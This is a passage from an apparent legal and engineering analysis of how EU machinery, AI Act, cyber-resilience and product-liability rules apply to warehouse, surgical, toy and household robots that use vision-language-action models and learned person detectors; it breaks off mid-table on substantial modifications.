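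Trained models are harder to fit into this system. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related machine controls, uses performance levels from a to e. Level d, a common requirement for robot safety functions, allows less than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. For software, the standard relies instead on a disciplined development process that starts with a specification, but nobody can completely specify what a person looks like to a camera.

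Testing alone could hardly replace that process. By the same arithmetic as for the 10,000 test picks, the integrator would need about three million hours of representative operation without a dangerous failure to show that a model meets level d's limit. Running continuously, one robot would need 342 years to reach that total, and a thousand robots would need about four months.

*ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from other AI that can affect how often the safety function has to act. The detector in the learned-stop robot performs a safety function. The VLA in the guarded robot is the second kind, because a badly trained VLA moves towards people more often and gives the monitor more chances to fail.

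### How often VLAs fail

Researchers usually measure whether a VLA completes its task, not whether it endangers anyone. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei et al., 2025) tested models on simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects, varying seven conditions, including camera position, lighting, object layout and the arm's starting position. Modest changes reduced success from 95% to below 30%. Changing the instructions had little effect, because the models tended to ignore them. A written instruction to keep away from people would therefore be a poor safeguard.

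Training can make a VLA safer. In *SafeVLA* (2025), Zhang and colleagues trained a model to complete tasks while keeping the number of unsafe events, such as collisions, below a limit. In simulation, total safety violations were 83.58% lower than with the best earlier method, and the model completed slightly more tasks. About a sixth of the violations remained, which is far too many for a function that protects people.

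*VLSA* (Hu et al., 2025) puts a safety layer between the VLA and the arm. The layer uses a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that limits how fast the arm may approach an obstacle. If *h* is the remaining distance to a safety margin around the obstacle, *h* may shrink by at most α × *h* per second, where α is a constant the engineer chooses. With α = 2, an arm half a metre from the margin may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and an arm 5 centimetres away at up to 10 centimetres per second. The layer changes the VLA's command only when the command would break this limit.

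In simulated tasks with added obstacles, the layer improved the rate of obstacle avoidance by 59.16% and task success by 17.25%. But its mathematical protection covers only obstacles that the system has located, and the researchers used another AI model to find them. If that model misses a worker, the layer won't keep the arm away from that person. An integrator that relied on such a layer to protect people would probably have built a learned-stop robot.

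None of these three studies reports the number of dangerous movements per hour near real people, which an integrator would need to compare a VLA with a certified monitor.

### The robot's maker and the builder of the installation

*ISO 10218*, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has long had two parts, and ISO revised both in 2025. Part 1 is for the maker of the robot, who must provide functions such as the protective stop and speed limits, and state the robot's stopping time and stopping distance. Part 2 is for the firm that builds the robot into an installation. This firm chooses the gripper, assesses the risks of the actual task and place, sets the distances at which the robot slows down or stops, and checks them on site.

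The Machinery Regulation divides responsibility in a similar way. A robot arm that cannot yet perform a specific application is "partly completed machinery". Its maker supplies assembly instructions and declares which requirements the arm meets, and the firm that completes the machine becomes the manufacturer. If another firm links the finished robot to a conveyor so they work as one unit, that firm can be the manufacturer of the whole assembly. It must then consider what happens when the conveyor starts while the arm is still above it.

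The integrator delivers the warehouse robot in the example ready for use, so the integrator does most of the work required by both parts of *ISO 10218*. Some of that work has to be done on site, because safe distances depend on the aisles, blind corners and how fast people walk through them. For questions about the wheeled base that a standard for industrial arms does not cover, integrators usually turn to ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks.

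*ISO 13482* (2014) covers personal care robots, such as a mobile robot that fetches things for someone at home, and excludes industrial robots. It has no separate part for installation builders. Households do not normally employ an engineer to measure stopping distances, so the maker has to foresee children, pets and untrained users. If the integrator sold its warehouse robot as a household helper, it would have to account for these risks itself.

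### The guarded robot

The VLA in the guarded robot is not a safety component under the Machinery Regulation, and no notified body has to assess it. Its publisher probably has no legal duties regarding the robot's mechanical safety. The maker of the monitor has to get it assessed as a Part B product. Any certificate the monitor has under the old Machinery Directive stays valid until it expires, but the Commission expects a supplementary assessment where new requirements apply, such as those on corruption.

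The integrator has to show that the monitor stops the arm in time. Assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the usual value in safety standards, and that the arm approaches at 1.5 metres per second. The monitor takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop:

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres until the arm stands still.
- The arm covers 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 metres before it starts to brake.
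- It covers about 0.23 metres while braking evenly.

The monitor must therefore trigger the stop when the person is at least 1.02 metres away, plus an allowance for measurement errors and an outstretched hand. The calculation assumes the worst direction of movement, so it holds whatever the VLA predicts. The monitor has to slow the arm beforehand near a corner where a person could appear within a metre.

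A monitor that watches for people doesn't prevent every accident. The VLA might open the gripper too early and drop a parcel on someone's foot, or stack a heavy box so poorly that it falls an hour later. The integrator could let the gripper open only above the belt, and keep heavy boxes off high shelves. If the integrator relies on the VLA to avoid such a hazard instead, the robot has no safeguard against it.

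There is also disagreement about how far a machine may rely on a monitor instead of a physical barrier. At the April meeting, France argued that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, conflicts with the Machinery Regulation because it would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. Some participants replied that physical guards should not be the only solution. Makers of mobile robots that share aisles with people need a clear answer, because these robots cannot work behind a fence.

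### The learned-stop robot

The detector in the learned-stop robot performs a safety function. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. If "self-evolving" includes frozen models, the detector needs assessment by a notified body and is probably also high-risk under the AI Act.

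If the integrator buys the detector as a finished safety component, the seller must arrange the assessment. An integrator that downloads a general model for recognising people and fine-tunes it must arrange the assessment itself, and the model's publisher probably has no obligations to it under the Machinery Regulation. The integrator may not know which images the publisher used for training, which makes it hard to convince a notified body that the model recognises people who are kneeling, carrying a large box or wearing a dark raincoat.

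The notified body has no settled method for this either. EUROGIP notes that harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available, although the essential requirements apply in full. Until those standards are available, manufacturers may rely on harmonised AI Act standards that cover the relevant requirements. The notified bodies' sheet on assessing such systems refers to the AI Act's requirements and predates the July amendment, so they will probably have to revise it.

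An integrator can sensibly keep the certified laser scanner and add the learned detector as an extra if the scanner alone is sufficient, but must not let workers rely on the detector. The notified bodies discuss a comparable case, in which a manufacturer fits a fixed guard with an interlock that no rule requires. Users may assume that the interlock makes the machine safe and stop switching off the power, so the interlock has to meet the full requirements. By analogy, workers who notice that the robot always stops when they wave at the camera may start walking in front of the robot.

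### The unguarded robot

An integrator that sells the unguarded robot can describe it in two ways, and both cause problems. If it claims that the VLA's training protects people, the VLA performs a safety function. The integrator then needs a notified body, at least if frozen models count as "self-evolving". It also has to show that a model with millions or billions of weights reliably avoids people. Given the published failure rates, it is very unlikely to be able to show this at present.

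If the integrator claims that the vision-language-action model (VLA) only moves parcels, the robot avoids Part A of Annex I, but nothing protects the worker. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards by design where possible, to add protective measures against the remaining risks, and only then to warn users. A wrong prediction by the VLA would lead directly to a hazardous situation, which section 1.2.1 of Annex III forbids. The integrator would break the law by selling the robot, even though no notified body had to assess it, and an authority might not notice until someone was injured.

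Under Annex III, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the manufacturer only has to come as close to it as possible. This will rarely help the integrator, because certified scanners and speed limits exist and would reduce the risk.

A robot without a monitor can still be lawful if its arm is too light, slow and soft to injure anyone, whatever the VLA predicts. An arm that sorts letters might meet this condition, but one that lifts warehouse parcels is unlikely to.

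A university can also run an unguarded VLA on a purpose-built research arm, because the Machinery Regulation does not cover machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. The exception does not cover a pilot project in a working warehouse, so if the laboratory lends its robot to a logistics company for a trial among the company's staff, someone has to take on the manufacturer's duties before the trial starts.

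## Which AI Act duties still reach a robot and its suppliers

Until July 2026, an integrator that relied on a learned detector to protect people could expect to follow rules for it in both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, removed most of the AI Act's rules for such detectors by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists EU product laws.

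Makers of high-risk AI must follow the AI Act directly for products under Section A laws, such as toys, medical devices and radio equipment. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, the EU institutions instead write matching requirements into the product law.

### What the amendment removed

Under the amended Article 2(2) of the AI Act, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 still apply to high-risk AI in machinery. The integrator of the learned-stop robot therefore has none of a provider's duties under the AI Act. It also no longer risks the Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, because Member States set the penalties under the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, will also apply once machinery law contains its own AI requirements.

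Article 60a may help robot makers because it lets Member States permit trials of high-risk AI in real conditions before a product goes on sale, under a plan agreed between the maker and an authority. An integrator could test the learned-stop robot in a working warehouse if its country adopts such a framework.

The exclusion covers only AI that is high-risk because of its role in product safety. If the robot's software also rates how quickly each worker clears the conveyor belt, it is high-risk under a separate list, Annex III of the AI Act, which includes AI that evaluates workers' performance. The rules for that list apply from 2 December 2027, even if the software runs on a machine. It is unclear how the rules apply to a single model that both detects people and rates them.

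Read literally, Article 2(2) also exempts a high-risk detector in a machine from the AI Act's prohibitions and transparency rules, while both still apply to a harmless chatbot in the same robot. The legislators are very unlikely to have intended this.

### The duties that return through the Machinery Regulation

The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. They have to apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15), as well as Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. For the person detector in the learned-stop robot, this could mean the following:

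| AI Act provision | Subject | Possible meaning for the person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Risk management | Keep identifying situations in which it misses people |
| Article 10 | Training and test data | Include workers who kneel, carry boxes or wear dark raincoats |
| Articles 11, 12 and 19 | Documentation and logs | Describe the model, record its detections and keep the records |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions and human oversight | Tell the warehouse where the detector is unreliable, and let staff intervene |
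| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Show that it still works under glare and against altered images |
| Article 17 | Quality management | Follow written procedures for design, testing and changes |
| Articles 72 and 73 | Monitoring and incident reports | Collect experience from warehouses and report serious injuries |

The duty in the last row would fill a gap for robots, because the CRA's reporting duties concern security incidents and attacks. If the detector simply misses a person, the CRA does not require a report.

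The Commission has some freedom in drafting these requirements, since they only have to "reflect" the AI Act's and provide a consistent level of protection. EUROGIP points out that the effect of the change depends on what the delegated acts contain. The acts will cover only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1), which the VLA in the guarded robot probably is not. If "self-evolving" excludes models that stop learning before the sale, the acts would not cover a detector that an integrator builds into its own robot either, and the new requirements would apply to few robots.

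Articles 25 and 26 are not on the list. Article 26 sets out deployers' duties, so a warehouse company that uses a high-risk robot has to look to other laws for its own. Article 25 makes suppliers help the firm responsible for a high-risk AI system. Without it, the integrator may have to show that its detector's training images were representative, while the company that trained the detector has no duty under this article to describe them. An integrator that buys the model can insist on this information in the contract, but one that downloads free weights has no such leverage.

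The Commission probably cannot close this gap through the delegated acts, because they can add health and safety requirements for AI in machinery but not duties for a model publisher that supplies no machinery.

### From January 2027 to August 2028

The AI Act's high-risk rules for products were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the amendment postponed them by a year in every sector. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, robot makers would not have had to follow them before August 2028. The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. From then until August 2028, a learned detector has to meet that regulation's existing requirements, for instance on control systems and protection against corruption, and may need assessment by a notified body. There are no detailed rules yet on its training data.

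Some parts of the AI Act already apply. According to the law firm Cooley, the prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The transparency rules for new AI systems and the Commission's powers to enforce the duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2026.

In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards, but only for the Machinery Regulation's requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems". This may help little before the delegated acts apply, because Annex III of the Machinery Regulation so far contains few such requirements.

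The European Union says the 2028 deadline is meant to avoid "a legal gap". But the exclusion in Article 2(2) already applies and does not depend on the delegated acts. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by two more, so the Commission would have to submit it by about the beginning of April 2028 to allow for the full four months. If the act is late or either institution objects, the AI Act's requirements are not restored in the meantime. Learned detectors in toys would then have to meet detailed AI requirements from August 2028, but those in industrial robots would not.

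The transition could also differ between robots. Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, makers can keep selling a type of high-risk AI system without meeting the new rules if they lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline and do not significantly change its design. A surgical robot launched in July 2028 could remain on sale for years with its original AI. This exemption refers to duties under the AI Act, so it would not clearly cover requirements in the Machinery Regulation. Unless the delegated acts include a similar rule, an integrator would have to adapt every warehouse robot it first supplies after the acts take effect, even if the model is years old.

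### For and against the change

The exclusion of machinery was among the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to the law firm Freshfields' overview of the amendment, *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026). Supporters argued that applying the AI Act on top of existing safety law would duplicate rules and hinder innovation. According to EUROGIP, manufacturers will no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

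That benefit is smaller than it sounds, because Article 43(3) of the AI Act already makes the AI requirements part of the assessment under the product law for Section A products. Makers can also add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management. The remaining overlap was in content, such as two sets of rules on logs and on protection against tampering.

The amending regulation contains arguments for both sides. According to Recital 42, applying both laws "might lead to overlaps". According to Recital 37, the AI Act's requirements address risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complement product laws "without duplicating them". The two recitals are partly compatible, because the Machinery Regulation is much newer than many other product laws and already covers self-evolving behaviour and tampering. The EU's 2009 toy safety directive covers neither.

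A better objection is that machinery left the AI Act first and gets its replacement rules later. For Section A products, by contrast, the new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements only where the product law already gives at least equivalent protection. The overlap argument is also no reason to drop Article 25, because the Machinery Regulation does not generally require suppliers of AI models to help robot makers.

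Medical device manufacturers have asked why they did not get the same relief, since they too must already comply with extensive product rules, according to *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption*, an article on surgical robots by the law firm Sidley.

### When suppliers must help the robot maker

Article 25 still applies to robots under Section A laws, such as surgical and toy robots. If one of these robots contains a high-risk AI safety component and the robot maker sells the two together under its own name, the maker is responsible for the component as its provider. The maker must then document how the component works and where it fails, even if another company trained the model.

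Under Article 25(4), the robot maker and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. This duty covers anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for the high-risk system. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page exempts those who make tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, publicly accessible under a free and open-source licence.

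The exemption does not mention AI models other than general-purpose ones. But excluding general-purpose models would be unnecessary if models did not count as components, so the publisher of a small open-source person detector should be exempt. The volunteer who maintains the motion planner should be exempt too, although selling training days could put this at risk, because recital 103 treats paid support for an AI component as monetisation.

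Article 25(2) applies when someone turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one. Suppose a company sells a hand-tracking system for video games, and the maker of a surgical robot uses it to stop the instruments when a nurse reaches in. The robot maker becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The games company must give it enough technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing.

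The games company can avoid all this by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the manual might be enough, so cautious companies will probably add one to every product. The robot maker can still use the system, but has to find out for itself when hand tracking fails.

Publishers of open-source AI should not put such a sentence in the licence as a ban, because a licence that forbids certain uses is no longer open-source. They could put it in the documentation as a statement of intended use, but they may not need it. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems probably already covers a system that is not high-risk when they release it.

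Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that Article 25(4) contains no such opt-out. He proposes requiring cooperation only from suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Other suppliers could rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless they knew about such use and accepted it. The paper is part of a Centre on Regulation in Europe series that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. Both companies sell AI services and would benefit from a narrow duty.

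Schnurr's proposal makes sense for a company whose web service a robot calls, but it causes a problem with free downloads. A publisher of open weights normally has no contract with the robot maker about a particular robot, so it would not have to cooperate. The legislators excluded general-purpose models from the open-source exemption, and his reading would leave that exclusion with almost no effect. The opposite reading is also a problem, because a publisher with 50,000 downloads could hardly sign an agreement with every firm that builds its model into a toy.

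Schnurr is more convincing on what suppliers should share, suggesting that a robot maker may ask for more information the more a component shapes the robot's risks. The supplier of a model that recognises tissue during surgery might have to describe its training data, its tests, and what makes it less accurate, such as smoke from cauterised tissue. The supplier of a model that sorts error messages would have to share much less.

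The July amendment also made breaches of either duty subject to fines, under the same ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover. Suppliers of AI for products do not risk such a fine before 2 August 2028, when Article 25 starts to apply to them. The Commission planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the AI value chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, may draft voluntary contract terms.

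### Is a VLA a general-purpose model?

Model publishers have their own duties if their model is general-purpose, and moving machinery to Section B did not change this. Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems.

Because this is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic calculations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The test is only indicative, so a model that meets it is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails it may be general-purpose if it is exceptionally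 versatile.

A rough calculation shows where a VLA might stand. A common rule of thumb puts training at 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, the small pieces into which a model breaks up text and images. Suppose a company trains a VLA with 3 billion parameters on 10,000 hours of robot recordings:

- At two snapshots per second and 1,000 tokens per snapshot, the recordings contain 72 billion tokens.
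- If the model goes through them ten times, it processes 720 billion tokens.
- The training takes 6 × 3 billion × 720 billion, or about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

This is about an eighth of the threshold, but it would have exceeded the draft guidelines' threshold, which was 10²² FLOP according to Freshfields. The Commission says it raised the figure because the smaller models in its examples came from non-commercial research groups, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the AI Act should cover.

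The calculation leaves out the underlying model. Developers often start from a vision-language model that another company trained on very large amounts of text and images, and that model may well already be general-purpose. A firm that modifies it becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the change is large enough.

Whether a VLA meets the language condition depends on how the developer built it. Some VLAs produce movements the way a chatbot produces words, and may still be able to describe a picture or answer a question. Others have a separate output stage for movements. A VLA that produces only movements fails the condition, however much computing went into it. A robot model that also generates video from text, for instance to predict what will happen when the arm moves, could meet the condition.

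None of the Commission's examples in this part of the guidelines concerns a robot. The closest are a model trained only to play chess or video games and one trained only to model weather or physical systems, and the Commission considers both too narrow. It also considers a speech transcription model too narrow, even though such a model can transcribe conversations on any subject. By analogy, a VLA that can pick up many kinds of objects might still perform only one task, moving things with an arm.

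However, a VLA that folds laundry, loads a dishwasher and sorts parcels on three kinds of robot seems to perform distinct tasks in different systems. The Act's requirement that a general-purpose model perform tasks "competently" may matter more for now, since small changes in camera position or lighting made the success rate of VLAs collapse in tests by Fei and colleagues. A VLA that produces only movements is therefore probably not a general-purpose model at present, but one that also converses well probably is if its training exceeded the threshold. The Commission's view could change as robot models improve, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

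### What Article 53 requires of an open publisher

Providers of general-purpose models normally have four duties under Article 53:

- Keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request.
- Give information about the model to firms that build it into their own AI systems.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

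Publishers of open-source models are exempt from the first two if they use a genuinely open licence, do not monetise the model, and publish its weights along with information on its architecture and use. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 800 times as much as in the VLA example.

An open publisher of a general-purpose VLA would therefore still need a copyright policy and a training summary. An integrator might learn from the summary that the developer used household videos from the internet and recordings of one type of arm. This is useful because it suggests the training data included few warehouses. But the publisher would not have to describe the model's known failures, which is the information the integrator needs most.

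Integrators of industrial robots can no longer rely on Article 25, but they can rely on the second duty in Article 53 unless the publisher qualifies for the open-source exemption. An integrator that licenses a closed general-purpose VLA is therefore entitled to information about it under the AI Act. One that uses an open VLA gets only the information the publisher chooses to release, but it also has the weights and can test them as thoroughly as it likes.

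### The warehouse arm

The July amendment changes little for the guarded robot, because its VLA was probably not high-risk before. If the VLA is general-purpose, its publisher has duties under Article 53, and the integrator has none under the AI Act's high-risk rules.

The integrator of the learned-stop robot must follow the Machinery Regulation from January 2027 and probably the delegated acts from August 2028. The detector's supplier does not have to sign an agreement under Article 25(4), whether the detector's licence is open or closed. The supplier has a manufacturer's duties only if it sells the detector separately as a safety component.

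### The surgical robot

Medical devices stay in Section A, and a notified body must assess a surgical robot under medical-device law. AI that guides the instruments or recognises tissue is therefore likely to be high-risk if its failure could injure the patient. From August 2028, the robot maker must meet the AI Act's requirements directly, unless the earlier sales exemption applies.

All the AI functions of a surgical robot probably fall under medical-device law, although Sidley suggests that AI for arm movement, collision avoidance or force limits could arguably belong to machinery law, and AI for image analysis to medical-device law. Medical-device law already requires such a robot to meet the machinery requirements that are more specific than its own. The whole arm also remains a medical device, so if the AI that limits its force fails and injures a patient, a medical device has caused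 the injury. Until there is guidance, the maker would be wise to apply the AI Act to every function that could harm the patient.

If the maker uses a volunteer's open-source image library, the volunteer has no duties to the maker under Article 25(4), but a company that supplies the tissue-recognition model under a closed licence must sign an agreement with the maker. The Commission could still reduce these duties, because Article 2(13) allows it to limit Articles 17 to 25, as well as the technical requirements, where medical-device law already offers equivalent protection.

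### The toy robot

Toys also stay in Section A. A model that stops a toy robot's gripper before it pinches a child's finger is a safety component, but a model that chooses which song the robot plays is not.

The other condition for being high-risk, that the toy "requires" a third-party assessment, is harder to judge. Under the toy safety directive, a maker can assess a toy itself if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the safety requirements. Otherwise, the maker needs a notified body. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the draft guidelines interpret this condition broadly, so it covers more products than businesses may have assumed.

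The amended Article 43(3) supports the broad reading. It lets makers of products with high-risk AI still choose self-assessment where the product law offers it, which would make no sense if products eligible for self-assessment could never contain high-risk AI. Makers may choose it only if they have also followed harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI Act's technical requirements.

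A talking toy robot is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published before the amendment, count serious psychological trauma as harm to health. A chatbot that could traumatise a child by malfunctioning might therefore be a safety component, even if it wasn't designed to protect anyone.

The language model behind the chatbot is very likely general-purpose. If the chatbot is high-risk, the model's publisher cannot rely on the open-source exemption in Article 25(4). The toy maker would then need a written agreement with the publisher, even if the toy maker only downloads the weights. If the publisher does not respond to a request for one, the toy maker can hardly comply without choosing another model.

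### The household robot

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules. This clearly excludes a robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi. It probably also excludes a robot with an arm that tidies rooms and loads the dishwasher, because official guidance on the old Machinery Directive describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking. A robot that helps people out of bed does not do housekeeping, so it is more likely to be machinery, or a medical device if it has a medical purpose.

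Which rules apply to the tidying robot depends on whether it has a Wi-Fi radio. With one, it falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, which also covers the safety of the whole product. Without one, a robot that runs on a 24-volt battery falls under neither that directive nor the low-voltage rules, which start at 75 volts for direct current. The exclusion from the machinery rules then no longer applies, so the robot counts as machinery even though it does the same work.

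The Radio Equipment Directive is listed in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so AI in the connected robot could in principle be high-risk. However, the directive always lets makers assess health and safety themselves. They may need a notified body only for other requirements, such as efficient use of the radio spectrum or protection of personal data, and only if they have not fully applied harmonised standards.

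Under the new Article 6(1c), an assessment for such reasons alone does not make the AI high-risk. Without this rule, the same person detector could have been high-risk in a robot with an unusual radio but not in one with an ordinary radio. The European Commission's draft excluded only interests that go beyond health, safety and fundamental rights, so assessments of data protection might still have counted. The final wording excludes them too.

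A connected household robot can rely on a learned detector to keep its arm away from a toddler, and no notified body has to check the detector. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI do not apply, and neither will the delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation. If the same firm sells the robot to warehouses, the detector may need an independent assessment, even though adult workers are easier to train and supervise than toddlers. The maker of the household version must still meet the radio directive's safety objectives, but it largely decides for itself what evidence is enough.

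| Robot | Main safety law | AI Act's high-risk rules | Must suppliers help under Article 25(4)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse arm with learned stop | Machinery Regulation | Only through delegated acts, by August 2028 | No |
| Surgical robot | Medical-device law | Directly, from August 2028 | Yes, except open-source suppliers of anything but general-purpose models |
| Toy robot with a learned safety function | Toy safety directive | Probably directly, from August 2028 | As for the surgical robot, if the AI is high-risk |
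| Household robot with Wi-Fi | Radio Equipment Directive | No | No |
| Household robot on a 24-volt battery, no radio | Machinery Regulation | As for the warehouse arm | No |

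## When changing the software makes someone else the manufacturer

After the integrator has sold the warehouse robot, open licences let anyone rewrite its planner or continue training its VLA. If a change is important enough, EU law treats it as a *substantial modification*, and whoever made the change can become a manufacturer. The four laws define the term differently, so a warehouse company can be the manufacturer of its modified robot under one law but not under another.

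### Four definitions

| Law | A change after the sale is substantial if | Whoever made it becomes the manufacturer if |
|---|---|---|
| CRA, Articles 3(30), 21 and 22 | it affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements, or alters the intended purpose that the original assessment covered | they are an importer or distributor, or they make the changed product available on the market |
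| Machinery Regulation, Articles 3(16) and 18 | the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine therefore needs protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or measures to keep it stable or strong enough | they are anyone except a non-professional user who changes their own machine for their own use |
| AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 25(1) | the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose | the AI system was high-risk and remains so |
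| PLD, Articles 4(18) and 8(2) | it is substantial under product safety rules or, if those set no threshold, it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and alters the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk | they made it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply the product or put it into service |

Under all four laws, it matters whether the original maker foresaw the change, although this appears only in recitals 38 and 39 of the CRA. The integrator therefore has some influence over who counts as the manufacturer. If its risk assessment covers customers fine-tuning the VLA within set limits, the integrator stays the manufacturer when they do so. If the assessment does not mention fine-tuning, responsibility may pass to the deployer. Deployers can rarely check what the assessment covers, because the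 integrator has to show it to authorities but not to customers.

The Machinery Regulation sets the strictest condition on danger, because the outcome depends on which protective measures the danger requires. Suppose the deployer trains the VLA to handle wine bottles, and the robot sometimes drops one. If a fixed tray under the gripper solves the problem, the deployer does not become the manufacturer, because the tray leaves the safety control system unchanged. The deployer does become the manufacturer if that system has to change, for example to add a sensor that keeps the gripper closed while someone stands below it. The deployer also becomes the manufacturer by training the robot to lift sacks so heavy that its base needs extra ballast. Under the CRA and the AI Act, a new purpose can be enough, even if it adds no danger.

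Only the PLD expressly refers to the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it makes a change itself, authorises or consents to it, or "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". Read literally, this means that any robot that receives updates would stay under the integrator's control, and no deployer could become its manufacturer by changing it. More plausibly, the ability to supply updates makes the integrator responsible for its own software after the sale, while responsibility for a customer's change depends on whether the integrator consented to it. According to a recital, a manufacturer does not consent to a new component merely by making it technically possible to add one.

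The PLD also borrows its threshold from product safety rules, but for robots the CRA and the Machinery Regulation set different thresholds. For example, a deployer might open an unprotected network port, which affects compliance with the CRA but requires no new guard under the Machinery Regulation. The PLD does not settle which threshold counts. If a worker were injured in an attack through that port, the worker would rely on the CRA threshold, while the deployer would rely on the one in the Machinery Regulation.

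The consequences also differ. Article 22 of the CRA limits the modifier's duties to the affected part, unless the change affects the security of the whole product (Springlex, *Article 22 Other cases in which obligations of manufacturers apply*, 2024). The original manufacturer stays responsible for the rest, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Under the Machinery Regulation, the modifier takes on a manufacturer's obligations (Taylor Wessing, *New rules for machinery products*, 2023), normally for the whole machine. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the modifier replaces the original provider for that AI system (European Commission). Under the PLD, the original manufacturer and the modifier can both count as manufacturers, but the modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect lies in a part it did not affect.

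### Security fixes, new features and spare parts

Under the final CRA guidance of July 2026, whether a change is a substantial modification depends on its effect. According to Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), neither the version number nor the amount of new code is decisive. Even a small convenience, such as a login that stays active between sessions, can be a substantial modification because an intruder could steal the stored login data.

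A new feature may not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer assessed its risks before the sale. The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* gives the example of a dashboard that at first only displays data from machines. If its manufacturer later lets it adjust and restart them, that is a substantial modification. In another example, the manufacturer sells a monitoring system with its control functions switched off but assesses their risks before the sale, so switching them on later is not a substantial modification. An integrator that expects its robot to take spoken orders from a phone one day would therefore benefit from including them in the first risk assessment.

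A security fix is normally not a substantial modification, even if it restricts what the product can do. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the final guidance makes an exception for fixes that create risks the original assessment did not foresee, for example by adding an interface that outsiders can reach. If the integrator repairs a faulty access check by moving it to a cloud server, and the robot then accepts commands only through that server, the repair has created a new target for attackers and may well be a substantial modification.

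Spare parts identical to the original fall outside the CRA. If the maker has discontinued a communication chip and supplies a newer one with different firmware, the new chip is a product in its own right, according to the draft guidance. Installing it does not substantially modify the machine if the machine's purpose and security risks stay the same. The Cybersecurity Coalition reports that, under the final guidance, even some replacements of a complete product can count as spare parts.

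The CRA guidance covers only security, which is not enough for a robot that runs a VLA. A replacement camera can be as secure as the old one but sit at a slightly different angle, and tests by Fei and colleagues suggest that the change in angle alone can make a VLA fail. The Machinery Regulation determines whether replacing the camera makes someone a new manufacturer.

A firm's duties also depend on whether it has modified a product or built a new one. Under the final guidance, a firm that assembles components into a new product under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if it bought the components. This leaves room for dispute when a firm buys finished robots, replaces the VLA and sells them under its own brand. If this counts as modifying the robots, the firm's duties may cover only the VLA, but if it counts as building a new product, they cover everything, including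 the motors' firmware.

### Five changes to the warehouse robot

In this table, the integrator sells the guarded robot, with its separate monitor, in January 2029, when all four laws apply in full. Article 25 of the AI Act no longer covers high-risk AI in machinery, so the last column shows who would be the provider after a comparable change to the high-risk AI in a surgical robot. A question mark means that the legal text is unclear.

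| Change | CRA | PLD | Machinery Regulation | AI Act (surgical robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator sends out a ROS 2 security patch | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator | Robot maker |
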